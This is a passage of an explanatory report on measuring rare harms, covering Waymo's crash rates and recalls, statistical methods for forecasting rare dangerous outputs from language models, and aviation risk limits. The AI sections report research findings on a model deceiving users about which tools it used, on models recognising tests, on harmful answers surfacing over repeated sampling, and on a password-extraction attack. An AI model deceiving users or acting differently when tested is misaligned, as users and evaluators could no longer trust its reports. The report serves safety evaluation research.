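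For their estimate for self-harm conversations, Mengesha and colleagues didn't rely on news reports, but they had to take failure rates from difficult tests. Abraham and colleagues tried other substitutes. They estimated deepfake use from the number of people who had bookmarked eight popular software projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and used Google search trends to adjust for public attention. A bookmark doesn't show whether someone made a deepfake or how many they made. Abraham and colleagues concluded that such data can't give an exact risk, and that expert panels should use it to judge whether a type of harm is rare, spreading or under control. They had a much better denominator for driverless cars, because California requires companies testing them to report both collisions and miles driven.

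## Driverless cars: fewer crashes per mile, and recalls over a few incidents

Unlike the number of court filings that AI helps to write, the number of miles a robotaxi company's cars drive is known. By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts all of their crashes, regardless of fault, and compares them with the crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

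| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
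| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |

(The totals in the first three rows follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo gives.)

Because its fleet is growing, Waymo advises readers to judge it by rates "instead of absolute counts". That is good advice, but the company tends to follow it only for the crashes its cars have had, and to use counts for the crashes they have avoided. In a June update, Waymo (2026) wrote, "These percentages describe a rate, but what they add up to is people." It estimated that its cars had avoided 47 serious crashes by the end of March. Three months later the estimate was 55, although the percentage had hardly changed.

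### How Waymo estimates human crashes

Waymo's human baseline comes from police crash reports and mileage records for passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. The baseline differs greatly between cities, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, used this approach to assess Waymo's record at 56.7 million miles.

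The comparison also has to count the same thing for human drivers and for Waymo. When two human drivers collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. The United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Waymo's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the first figure would make its cars look nearly twice as dangerous as they are.

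Based on a federal estimate, Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police, and it raises the human baseline by nearly half to account for them. Without that correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes for its cars would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't make this correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, so those comparisons may slightly understate how many fewer crashes its cars have.

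The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on only three crashes. If we treat the baseline as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%.

### Independent checks

Waymo evaluates its own cars and also holds the best data on them. Lin and colleagues argue that this makes open methods and independent replication important, but doesn't invalidate Waymo's results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, has now made its own comparison.

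Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024. To make these comparable with police records, they kept only the 159 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). They had 81% fewer injury crashes (68% to 89%).

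Teoh and colleagues describe their count of reportable crashes as conservative, but their own check doesn't clearly support this. It implies that police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, slightly more than the 159 they kept. Raising Waymo's total in the same proportion would still leave its crash rate 64% below the human rate.

The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, based on two crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco figure.

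The estimated reduction in crashes also depends on the baseline used for human drivers. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues use a baseline of about 1.3 per million miles, and Waymo uses one five times as high. Teoh and colleagues' baseline also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's gives more weight to the busy streets its cars use and includes unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, and Waymo reports 90% fewer. Both reductions are large, but the exact size is uncertain.

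About half the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes of driverless cars from several companies with crashes of human-driven cars. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones. When the driverless car had someone inside, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as injury crashes.

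When a robotaxi crashes with nobody inside, it has no occupants to injure. This is a real benefit unless robotaxis add a lot of traffic. At Waymo's reported injury rate, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before the number of injury crashes increased.

Critics also object that the average human driver is too low a standard. The average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive, and Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. It cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent-model cars driven by people. This comparison accounts for the age of the cars, but it doesn't single out better drivers.

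All these results apply to one company in a few places. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president as saying the cars are safer "on a limited scale". Quartz (2026) notes that they travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Other companies publish few or no mileage figures, so researchers can't calculate comparable rates for them. Jang could still examine which kinds of crash their cars had. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about an eighth as often as another vehicle hit them. The ratio was similar when Waymo's crashes were excluded, but too few crashes remained to be confident of it.

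### Why death rates take so long to establish

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving driverless cars from 2021 to 2024. This is weak evidence that Waymo's cars prevent deaths. Human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on comparable roads. Over Waymo's 50 million miles, they would be expected to have about 1.1, and would have none about a third of the time by chance.

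Waymo doesn't publish a separate death rate. It says it hasn't driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison. Its category of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so at most three of the crashes in the first table were fatal. People have died in crashes involving its cars since 2024. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. Such a crash is little evidence of how well the Waymo drove, but human crash statistics include similar ones.

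In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to establish a death rate. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles at the time. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109, by the rule of three).

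Waymo had almost reached that distance by June 2026, and at more than 4 million miles a week it would have passed it soon afterwards. But that distance is enough only if there have been no deaths. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and three raise it to about 710 million.

The required distance also depends on the baseline. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human death rate at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, and the higher figure would cut the distance to 214 million miles. With the rate of 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles from the IIHS data, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. That baseline suits Waymo's record better because it covers the same cities, leaves out freeways and counts vehicles instead of deaths.

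Measuring a death rate precisely takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To measure the rate to within 20%, a company would need data that included about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or more than 40 years at Waymo's current pace. The software would change many times in those years. Waymo already combines miles from different versions, so its figures are an average of past and present cars.

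### The school bus recall

On 10 December 2025, Waymo filed a recall because its cars could drive past stopped school buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). Schools in Austin recorded 19 incidents and schools in Atlanta recorded six (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*).

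Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of that month. If all 25 incidents had happened by then, the rate was one per 6.8 million miles. But most of those miles were outside Austin. Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin by June 2026, so the rate there was at least one incident per 1.1 million miles.

Miles are a poor denominator for illegal passes of stopped school buses, because a car can make this error only when it meets such a bus. If Waymo's cars in Austin met one every 5,000 miles, they would have met about 4,200 in 21 million miles and illegally passed one in every 220. There seems to be no public figure for how many they met.

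Surveys of bus drivers by an association of state school transport directors suggest that human drivers also pass stopped school buses, about 40 million times a year in the United States, or roughly once per 80,000 miles driven. Waymo's cars may well have been better than human drivers even at the task that led to their recall, though the comparison is loose because the surveys and the schools in Austin may not detect the same share of incidents.

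There were still good reasons to act. Children getting off a bus may walk into the road because they expect traffic to stop, so a single error could kill a child. Every affected car ran software with the same flaw, so any of them could repeat the mistake. The remedy was also minor compared with the possible harm. Waymo updated the software and didn't have to withdraw its cars, so they could keep preventing other crashes.

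### More recalls and investigations in 2026

The update didn't fully solve the problem. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update in November 2025.

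This doesn't show that the error rate rose. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so incidents could have increased even if each encounter with a bus had become safer. NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents" but has withheld the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The public therefore has neither a rate nor a full count. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026, but police don't cite every incident, and schools close for the summer.

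On 30 November, Waymo announced two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes cars that entered closed freeway lanes and cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo's comparison with human drivers, which found 82% fewer injury crashes, leaves out freeways, so it doesn't measure how serious the freeway problem is. Federal investigators are also examining a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

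### What counts as a defect

American law requires a maker to recall a vehicle with a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, even if the vehicle drives no worse than a human. The usual test for a defect comes from *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a case about pickup truck wheels that broke. General Motors blamed owners who had overloaded their trucks. The appeals court held that a vehicle or part is defective if it has a "significant number of failures" in normal use, which includes foreseeable misuse. Failures from ordinary wear don't count. The court defined "significant" as more than trivial.

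The test uses failure rates as well as counts. To decide whether the number of failures is significant, a court considers how often the part fails, how often comparable parts fail, and how important the part is to safety. A few failures of a steering system can therefore matter more than many failures of a radio.

A good safety record in other respects doesn't remove the duty to recall a defect. A manufacturer with excellent brakes must still recall dangerous wheels, and fewer crashes at intersections don't excuse driving past stopped school buses. But it isn't obvious how to calculate a failure rate for software. All 3,067 recalled Waymos had the flaw, yet schools in Austin and Atlanta recorded only 25 incidents. The failure rate could be 100% if it counts cars with the flaw, under 1% if it divides incidents by cars, or unknown if it divides incidents by encounters with school buses. Waymo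 filed the school bus recall itself, so no court had to decide which rate to use.

### How much safer people want driverless cars to be

Many people will accept driverless cars only if they are much safer than human drivers. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some judged the risk from self-driving vehicles and others judged human-driven ones. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerated equally. About half of the participants hoped for a risk around a hundredth of today's.

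Waymo's cars are about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers by Waymo's own figures for injury crashes, and about three times as safe by Teoh and colleagues' figures for all reportable crashes. Whether they meet the lower of these standards may therefore depend on the measure. Proving that they meet the higher one for deaths would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death, or more than 130 years at Waymo's current pace.

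Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, ran three experiments with 4,566 people to study why people demand that driverless cars be much safer than human drivers. They point to a general distrust of algorithms and to people's belief that they drive better than average. Someone who believes this won't be impressed by a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver. Many of these people must be wrong about their own skill, but a sober, careful driver does have a lower risk than the average that Waymo uses for comparison.

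These surveys asked about imagined risks, and people might answer differently after riding in a robotaxi. The head of GHSA, an association of state road safety offices, also complains of a double standard. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human*, he says that people have expected driverless cars "to be flawless" while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

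### Whether to deploy early or wait

If people refuse driverless cars until they are nearly perfect, human drivers will go on killing people in the meantime. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017), also of RAND, tried to estimate how many more people would die because of the delay. They simulated many possible futures in which the United States allowed driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, or waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. Over several decades, waiting never saved more lives in the futures they examined, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Early deployment does well because slightly safer cars begin saving lives at once and then improve.

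Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so at 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about 35,200 people die. If every car were driverless and the death rate were 10% lower, about 31,700 people a year would still die in crashes involving driverless cars. Supporters could cite the 3,500 lives saved each year and critics the remaining deaths, and both would be correct.

Driverless cars would prevent some drunk-driving deaths, but they might hit cyclists whom attentive drivers would have avoided. Early deployment could therefore increase the risk to some people while reducing the average risk. Kalra and Groves' totals don't show whether the new risk would fall mostly on passengers, who benefit from the service, or on pedestrians and cyclists, who may not.

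A related objection is that a child crossing the road, unlike a passenger in a robotaxi, hasn't consented to the risk. This is a strong argument for public oversight but a weaker one for a ban, because the child hasn't consented to share the road with drunk drivers either.

Driverless cars can also make errors that hardly any human would. In 2023, a car from Waymo's rival Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and dragged her along the road. Other road users find it harder to protect themselves from behaviour they can't predict, and a whole fleet may share the same flaw. These may be reasons to treat such errors differently from ordinary ones, even when the expected harm is the same.

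Strange errors can also delay the benefits of the technology. Teoh and colleagues write that two notorious crashes were enough to shut down the driverless programmes of Uber and Cruise. If releasing cars early makes such crashes more likely, it could lead to more deaths by setting the technology back. The case for early deployment is therefore weaker if the public is likely to react to crashes in a way that shuts programmes down.

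Waymo's record has also changed the choice that regulators face. Waymo estimates that its cars already have over 75% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, as do Teoh and colleagues. In a city where Waymo operates, a new service that was only 10% safer than human drivers would save lives if it replaced them, but would increase deaths if it mainly took passengers from Waymo.

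## Dangerous outputs too rare to appear in tests

A crash count is a fair way to judge robotaxis, because ten crashes do roughly ten times as much harm as one. But some AI failures could be so severe that the right measure is the chance of at least one, rather than the average error rate or the total. If a chatbot gave someone the help they needed to make a weapon that killed thousands of people, it would hardly matter whether it had given such help once or five times that year.

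As in the rule of three, if each of *n* queries independently has a small probability *p* of causing the failure, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Therefore:

**Chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)**

Here *np* is the expected count and e is about 2.718. This table uses a failure rate of one in a million.

| Queries | Expected count | Chance of at least one failure |
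|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

A million queries would produce one failure on average, but the chance of at least one is only 63%, because some batches of a million would contain two or more failures and others none.

When the expected number of failures is far below 1, it almost equals the chance of at least one failure, and halving the failure rate halves both. This no longer holds when the expected number is high. At 10 million queries, a safeguard that halved the rate would cut the expected number of failures from 10 to 5, but would lower the chance of at least one only from 99.995% to 99.3%. The safeguard would therefore help a lot if each failure harmed one person, but very little if a single failure would be catastrophic.

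At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, keeping the chance of such a failure to 1% a year would require a failure rate of about one in 90 trillion messages. No company could confirm a rate that low by running tests and counting failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that it takes about 10 million runs to measure even a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value.

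### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to predict failure rates before release by using real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' past conversations with an older model, removed the last reply, and had the new model write its own. An AI grader then looked for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving the user about which tools the model had used. After the release, they ran the same grader on real conversations to check the forecasts. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

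The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Where a behaviour's rate changed by at least half, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the live product, which they expect to be able to fix.

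Replaying conversations also reduces the risk that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each type of conventional test as tests. It gave the same label to about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of replayed ones.

However, the method can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour at that limit would occur 12,500 times daily. If a catastrophic failure happened once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million would have about a 10% chance of including it. Outsiders have even less data. OpenAI also replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. In a sample of that size, a behaviour must occur in about 0.003% of conversations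 to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

### Forecasting from the riskiest test queries

A test in which nothing goes wrong may still show how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to use this information to forecast behaviour across a larger set of queries. A chatbot can answer the same query differently each time, and the chance that a given query produces a certain behaviour is called its elicitation probability. Even if all 1,000 queries in a test get safe answers, some will have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the forecast is based on the highest ones.

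Let Q(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. It is roughly the highest value to expect among *n* queries. To forecast it, Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

**ψ = −log(−log p)**

A higher score means a riskier query. They then assume that, among the riskiest queries, every fixed increase in the score makes queries rarer by the same factor. In symbols, if S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ:

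**log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b**

On a graph of log S against ψ, this is a straight line that slopes downwards, so *a* is negative. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/*n* and solving for the score gives the forecast for *n* queries:

**ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a**

Reversing the first formula turns this score back into a probability, Q(*n*). If we write Q(*n*) as one in 10ᵏ, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies *k* by the same fraction. In the invented example below, that fraction is three quarters.

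| Queries | k | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (tested) | 6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |

A company that sent each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no failures. But the line predicts that a million users' queries would include one query with a 1 in 340 chance of producing a dangerous answer.

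The chance of at least one failure depends on all the queries, and not only on the riskiest. If query *i* has an elicitation probability of *pᵢ*, it is:

**1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)**

Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single query is likely to produce the behaviour.

They tested the method on several of Anthropic's Claude models, with up to 100,000 computer-written queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the numbers of queries they tried, 72% were that close. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000.

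Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they could persuade a company to release an unsafe model. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high, but 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

### What a small test leaves out

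Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and their larger query sets from the same source, but they acknowledge that real attackers adapt to the model and that people find new uses for it. The larger sets were also at most 1,000 times the size of the test sets, whereas a company would need to extrapolate much further, from thousands of queries to billions.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real users' prompts from WildChat that were marked as toxic. They measured how likely each prompt was to make a model begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low.

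According to the paper, the method relies on two assumptions. The line must stay straight far beyond the test data, and the test must include the kinds of query that turn out to be riskiest. The second assumption is hard to check. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were especially effective attacks. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of including none of these attacks, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of including at least one. A line fitted only to ordinary prompts contains no information about the attacks.

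Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made the model much less likely to reveal the password. But the training needs a safeguard, because in a version without one, the forecasts improved while the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

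### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A forecast across different queries doesn't cover someone who repeats the same one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around safeguards. They first took one answer to each request with the randomness switched off, then 10,000 answers to each with it on.

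| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on a single try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to only five of the 313 requests on a single try, but to about 232 of them (74%) at least once in 10,000 tries. The 74% is a share of requests, not answers. If each of those 232 requests had produced only one harmful answer, about 0.007% of all answers would have been harmful. A single try also couldn't distinguish Llama-3.1-8B from Qwen2.5-7B, although Llama gave harmful answers to noticeably more requests over many tries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) likewise found that models with similar scores on a conventional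 safety test could fail at very different rates when asked the same thing repeatedly.

An AI grader decided which answers were harmful, and even a very good grader will make mistakes over 10,000 tries. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would seem to have produced a harmful answer even if none had. The table suggests that the grader did better than that. If it raised false alarms equally often for every model, they could explain at most the 17.9% found for Olmo-3-7B, far less than Llama's 74%.

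Few people would type the same request 10,000 times, but a program could, and a company that watches for repeated attempts could block it. Attackers can also improve their chances by changing the wording. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. This could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A company that tested only the original wording would conclude that the request was safe.

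### Importance sampling

Nobody can observe a probability of 5 in a trillion by asking and counting. Angell and colleagues estimated it with importance sampling, a standard technique for studying rare events. They took their samples from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers much more often. They then gave each harmful answer a weight that reflects how much less likely the original model would be to produce it:

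**Estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)**

The sum covers all *k* samples. For each answer *x*, p(x) is the probability that the original model would give it, q(x) is the probability that the altered model would, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original model is then 20% divided by 2,000, or one in 10,000. A researcher who sampled the altered model 500 times would have about 100 harmful answers to base the estimate on. The original model would probably produce none in 500 samples, since the expected count is 0.05.

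Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary counting to get equally good estimates. The reduction depends on how closely the altered model resembles the original. If the original model can fail in a way that the altered one hardly ever does, the estimate will usually be too low. They checked their results against 10,000 ordinary samples, which is enough to confirm a probability of one in 1,000 but not one in a trillion, so the smallest estimates are much less certain. The technique also requires access to the model's internal workings, which the makers of the most popular chatbots don't release, so outside researchers can't use it in this form on those chatbots.

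Importance sampling can also focus on the questions instead of the answers. Kim and colleagues generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. They then sampled more heavily from the versions that models tended to get wrong, and corrected for the oversampling. This reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156. Two models both got more than 99.9% of one problem's versions right, but one failed 2.4 times as often as the other.

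*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only a model's answers, so it works on commercial models such as GPT-5.4. The method breaks one rare event into several more common ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long one, and one in ten of those an extremely long one, the probability of an extremely long answer is one in 1,000. The researchers needed as few as 200 runs for an estimate. But they studied wastefully long and repetitive answers, not dangerous ones, and used computer-generated prompts. They warn that their probabilities are for comparing models and don't show how often the behaviour happens in real use.

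Schwarzer and Niekum point out that using techniques that make failures more common may be dangerous even in a test, because it means deliberately causing many severe failures. The danger is small when a chatbot writes a harmful paragraph that only the testers see, but greater when an AI agent can send messages or change files.

### When failures come in clusters

The formula at the start of this section assumes that failures are independent, but AI systems often fail repeatedly for the same reason. In Kim and colleagues' maths problem about juggling balls, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came from versions that contained the fraction 2/7. Broadwater also treats answers as independent, but calls this a practical approximation and warns that it can make estimates look more certain than they are.

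Clustering changes the chance of at least one failure even when the expected number of failures stays the same. For example, a company might be about to release a model without knowing whether it has a hidden flaw.

| How failures arise | Expected count | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, at one in a million over a million queries | 1 | 63% |
| A 10% chance of a flaw that causes 10 failures | 1 | 10% |
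| A 1% chance of a flaw that causes 100 failures | 1 | 1% |

If a single failure would be a catastrophe, a system is safer when its failures occur together, given the same failure rate for each step. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives a measured example from an AI security system in which two steps each failed 5% of the time. If the failures had been independent, at least one step would have failed in 9.75% of cases and both in 0.25%. Because the failures tended to occur together, at least one step failed in 8.33% of cases and both failed in 1.67%.

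Safeguards offer less protection when their failures cluster. Suppose a company has ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, and a catastrophe happens only if all ten fail. If they fail independently, the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10 billion. If they all fail in the same situations, it is still 10%, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out. A company that multiplied the ten failure rates together could underestimate the risk by a factor of a billion.

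### From a dangerous answer to a catastrophe

A dangerous answer does not by itself cause a catastrophe. To save computing time, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the chance that a model would produce one particular sentence about each topic. Someone who read that sentence would still need the intention, skill and materials to do harm, and might have found the same information in a library. Many of the requests Angell and colleagues used are less extreme, such as one for help writing a deceptive email. Such harms add up across victims, so their expected number is a better measure than the chance of at least one.

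Even for the worst harms, the chance of at least one dangerous answer can be the wrong measure of risk. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 dangerous answers a year, and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe. At least one dangerous answer is then virtually certain, but the chance of a catastrophe is about 1% a year. A safeguard that halved the number of dangerous answers would also halve the chance of a catastrophe, to about 0.5%, but it would seem useless by the first measure because at least one dangerous answer would still be virtually certain.

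The one-in-100,000 chance that an answer leads to a catastrophe is the hardest part of this calculation to obtain. Replayed conversations, fitted lines and importance sampling all estimate how often a model produces a certain kind of answer, but none of them measures what happens after someone reads it. If the true chance were one in 1,000, the same 1,000 answers would create a 63% chance of a catastrophe each year.

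## Aircraft, benzene and industrial plants: how regulators set a tolerable risk

For decades, regulators of aircraft, air pollution and industrial plants have decided what chance of a catastrophe is low enough, and have published their reasoning. Aviation regulators limit how often each kind of failure may happen, American pollution regulators start from the risk to the most exposed person, and British safety regulators consider both individual risk and the frequency of accidents that kill many people.

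### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Anyone who designs an airliner must show that each failure that could kill many people is "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean about one in a billion per hour of flight. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces this figure to the British regulators who certified Concorde. They reasoned in three steps:

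1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. Faults in the aircraft's systems caused about 10% of them, or one per 10 million hours. A new design should do no worse.
3. Checking that total would mean analysing every system on the aircraft together, which was impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, such as a total loss of control, and gave each an equal share.

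**(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour**

The first two inputs came from rough estimates of past accidents. The third was chosen for convenience, and *System Design and Analysis*, the equivalent guidance from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities, calls it arbitrary.

The limit applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft, so the number of accidents it allows depends on how many such conditions there are and how many hours aircraft fly. American commercial aircraft flew nearly 18 million hours in 1999, according to *Aviation Safety* (2000), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. At one in a billion per flight hour, a single failure condition would cause an accident about once every 56 years at that level of flying. If every aircraft had 100 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, they would cause nearly two accidents a year. The FAA stresses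 that its figures are not goals for the accident rate. It has kept them since Concorde because airliners' safety in service has remained acceptable.

The limits loosen as severity falls.

| Failure condition | Typical effect on people aboard | Highest rate allowed per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | About 1 in 1 billion |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
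| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Minor | Discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |

Regulators allow failures to happen 100 times as often with each step down in severity. If a catastrophic failure killed 200 people and a hazardous one killed two, both limits would allow the same expected number of deaths per hour. These steps are much larger than those between the weights of 1, 8 and 24 that Wu and colleagues gave to mild, moderate and severe errors in medical advice.

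Confirming the strictest limit by counting failures in flight would take, by the rule of three, 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 167 years of American commercial flying at the 1999 level. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often they would fail together. For example, if an aircraft crashes only when three independent units all fail, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion.

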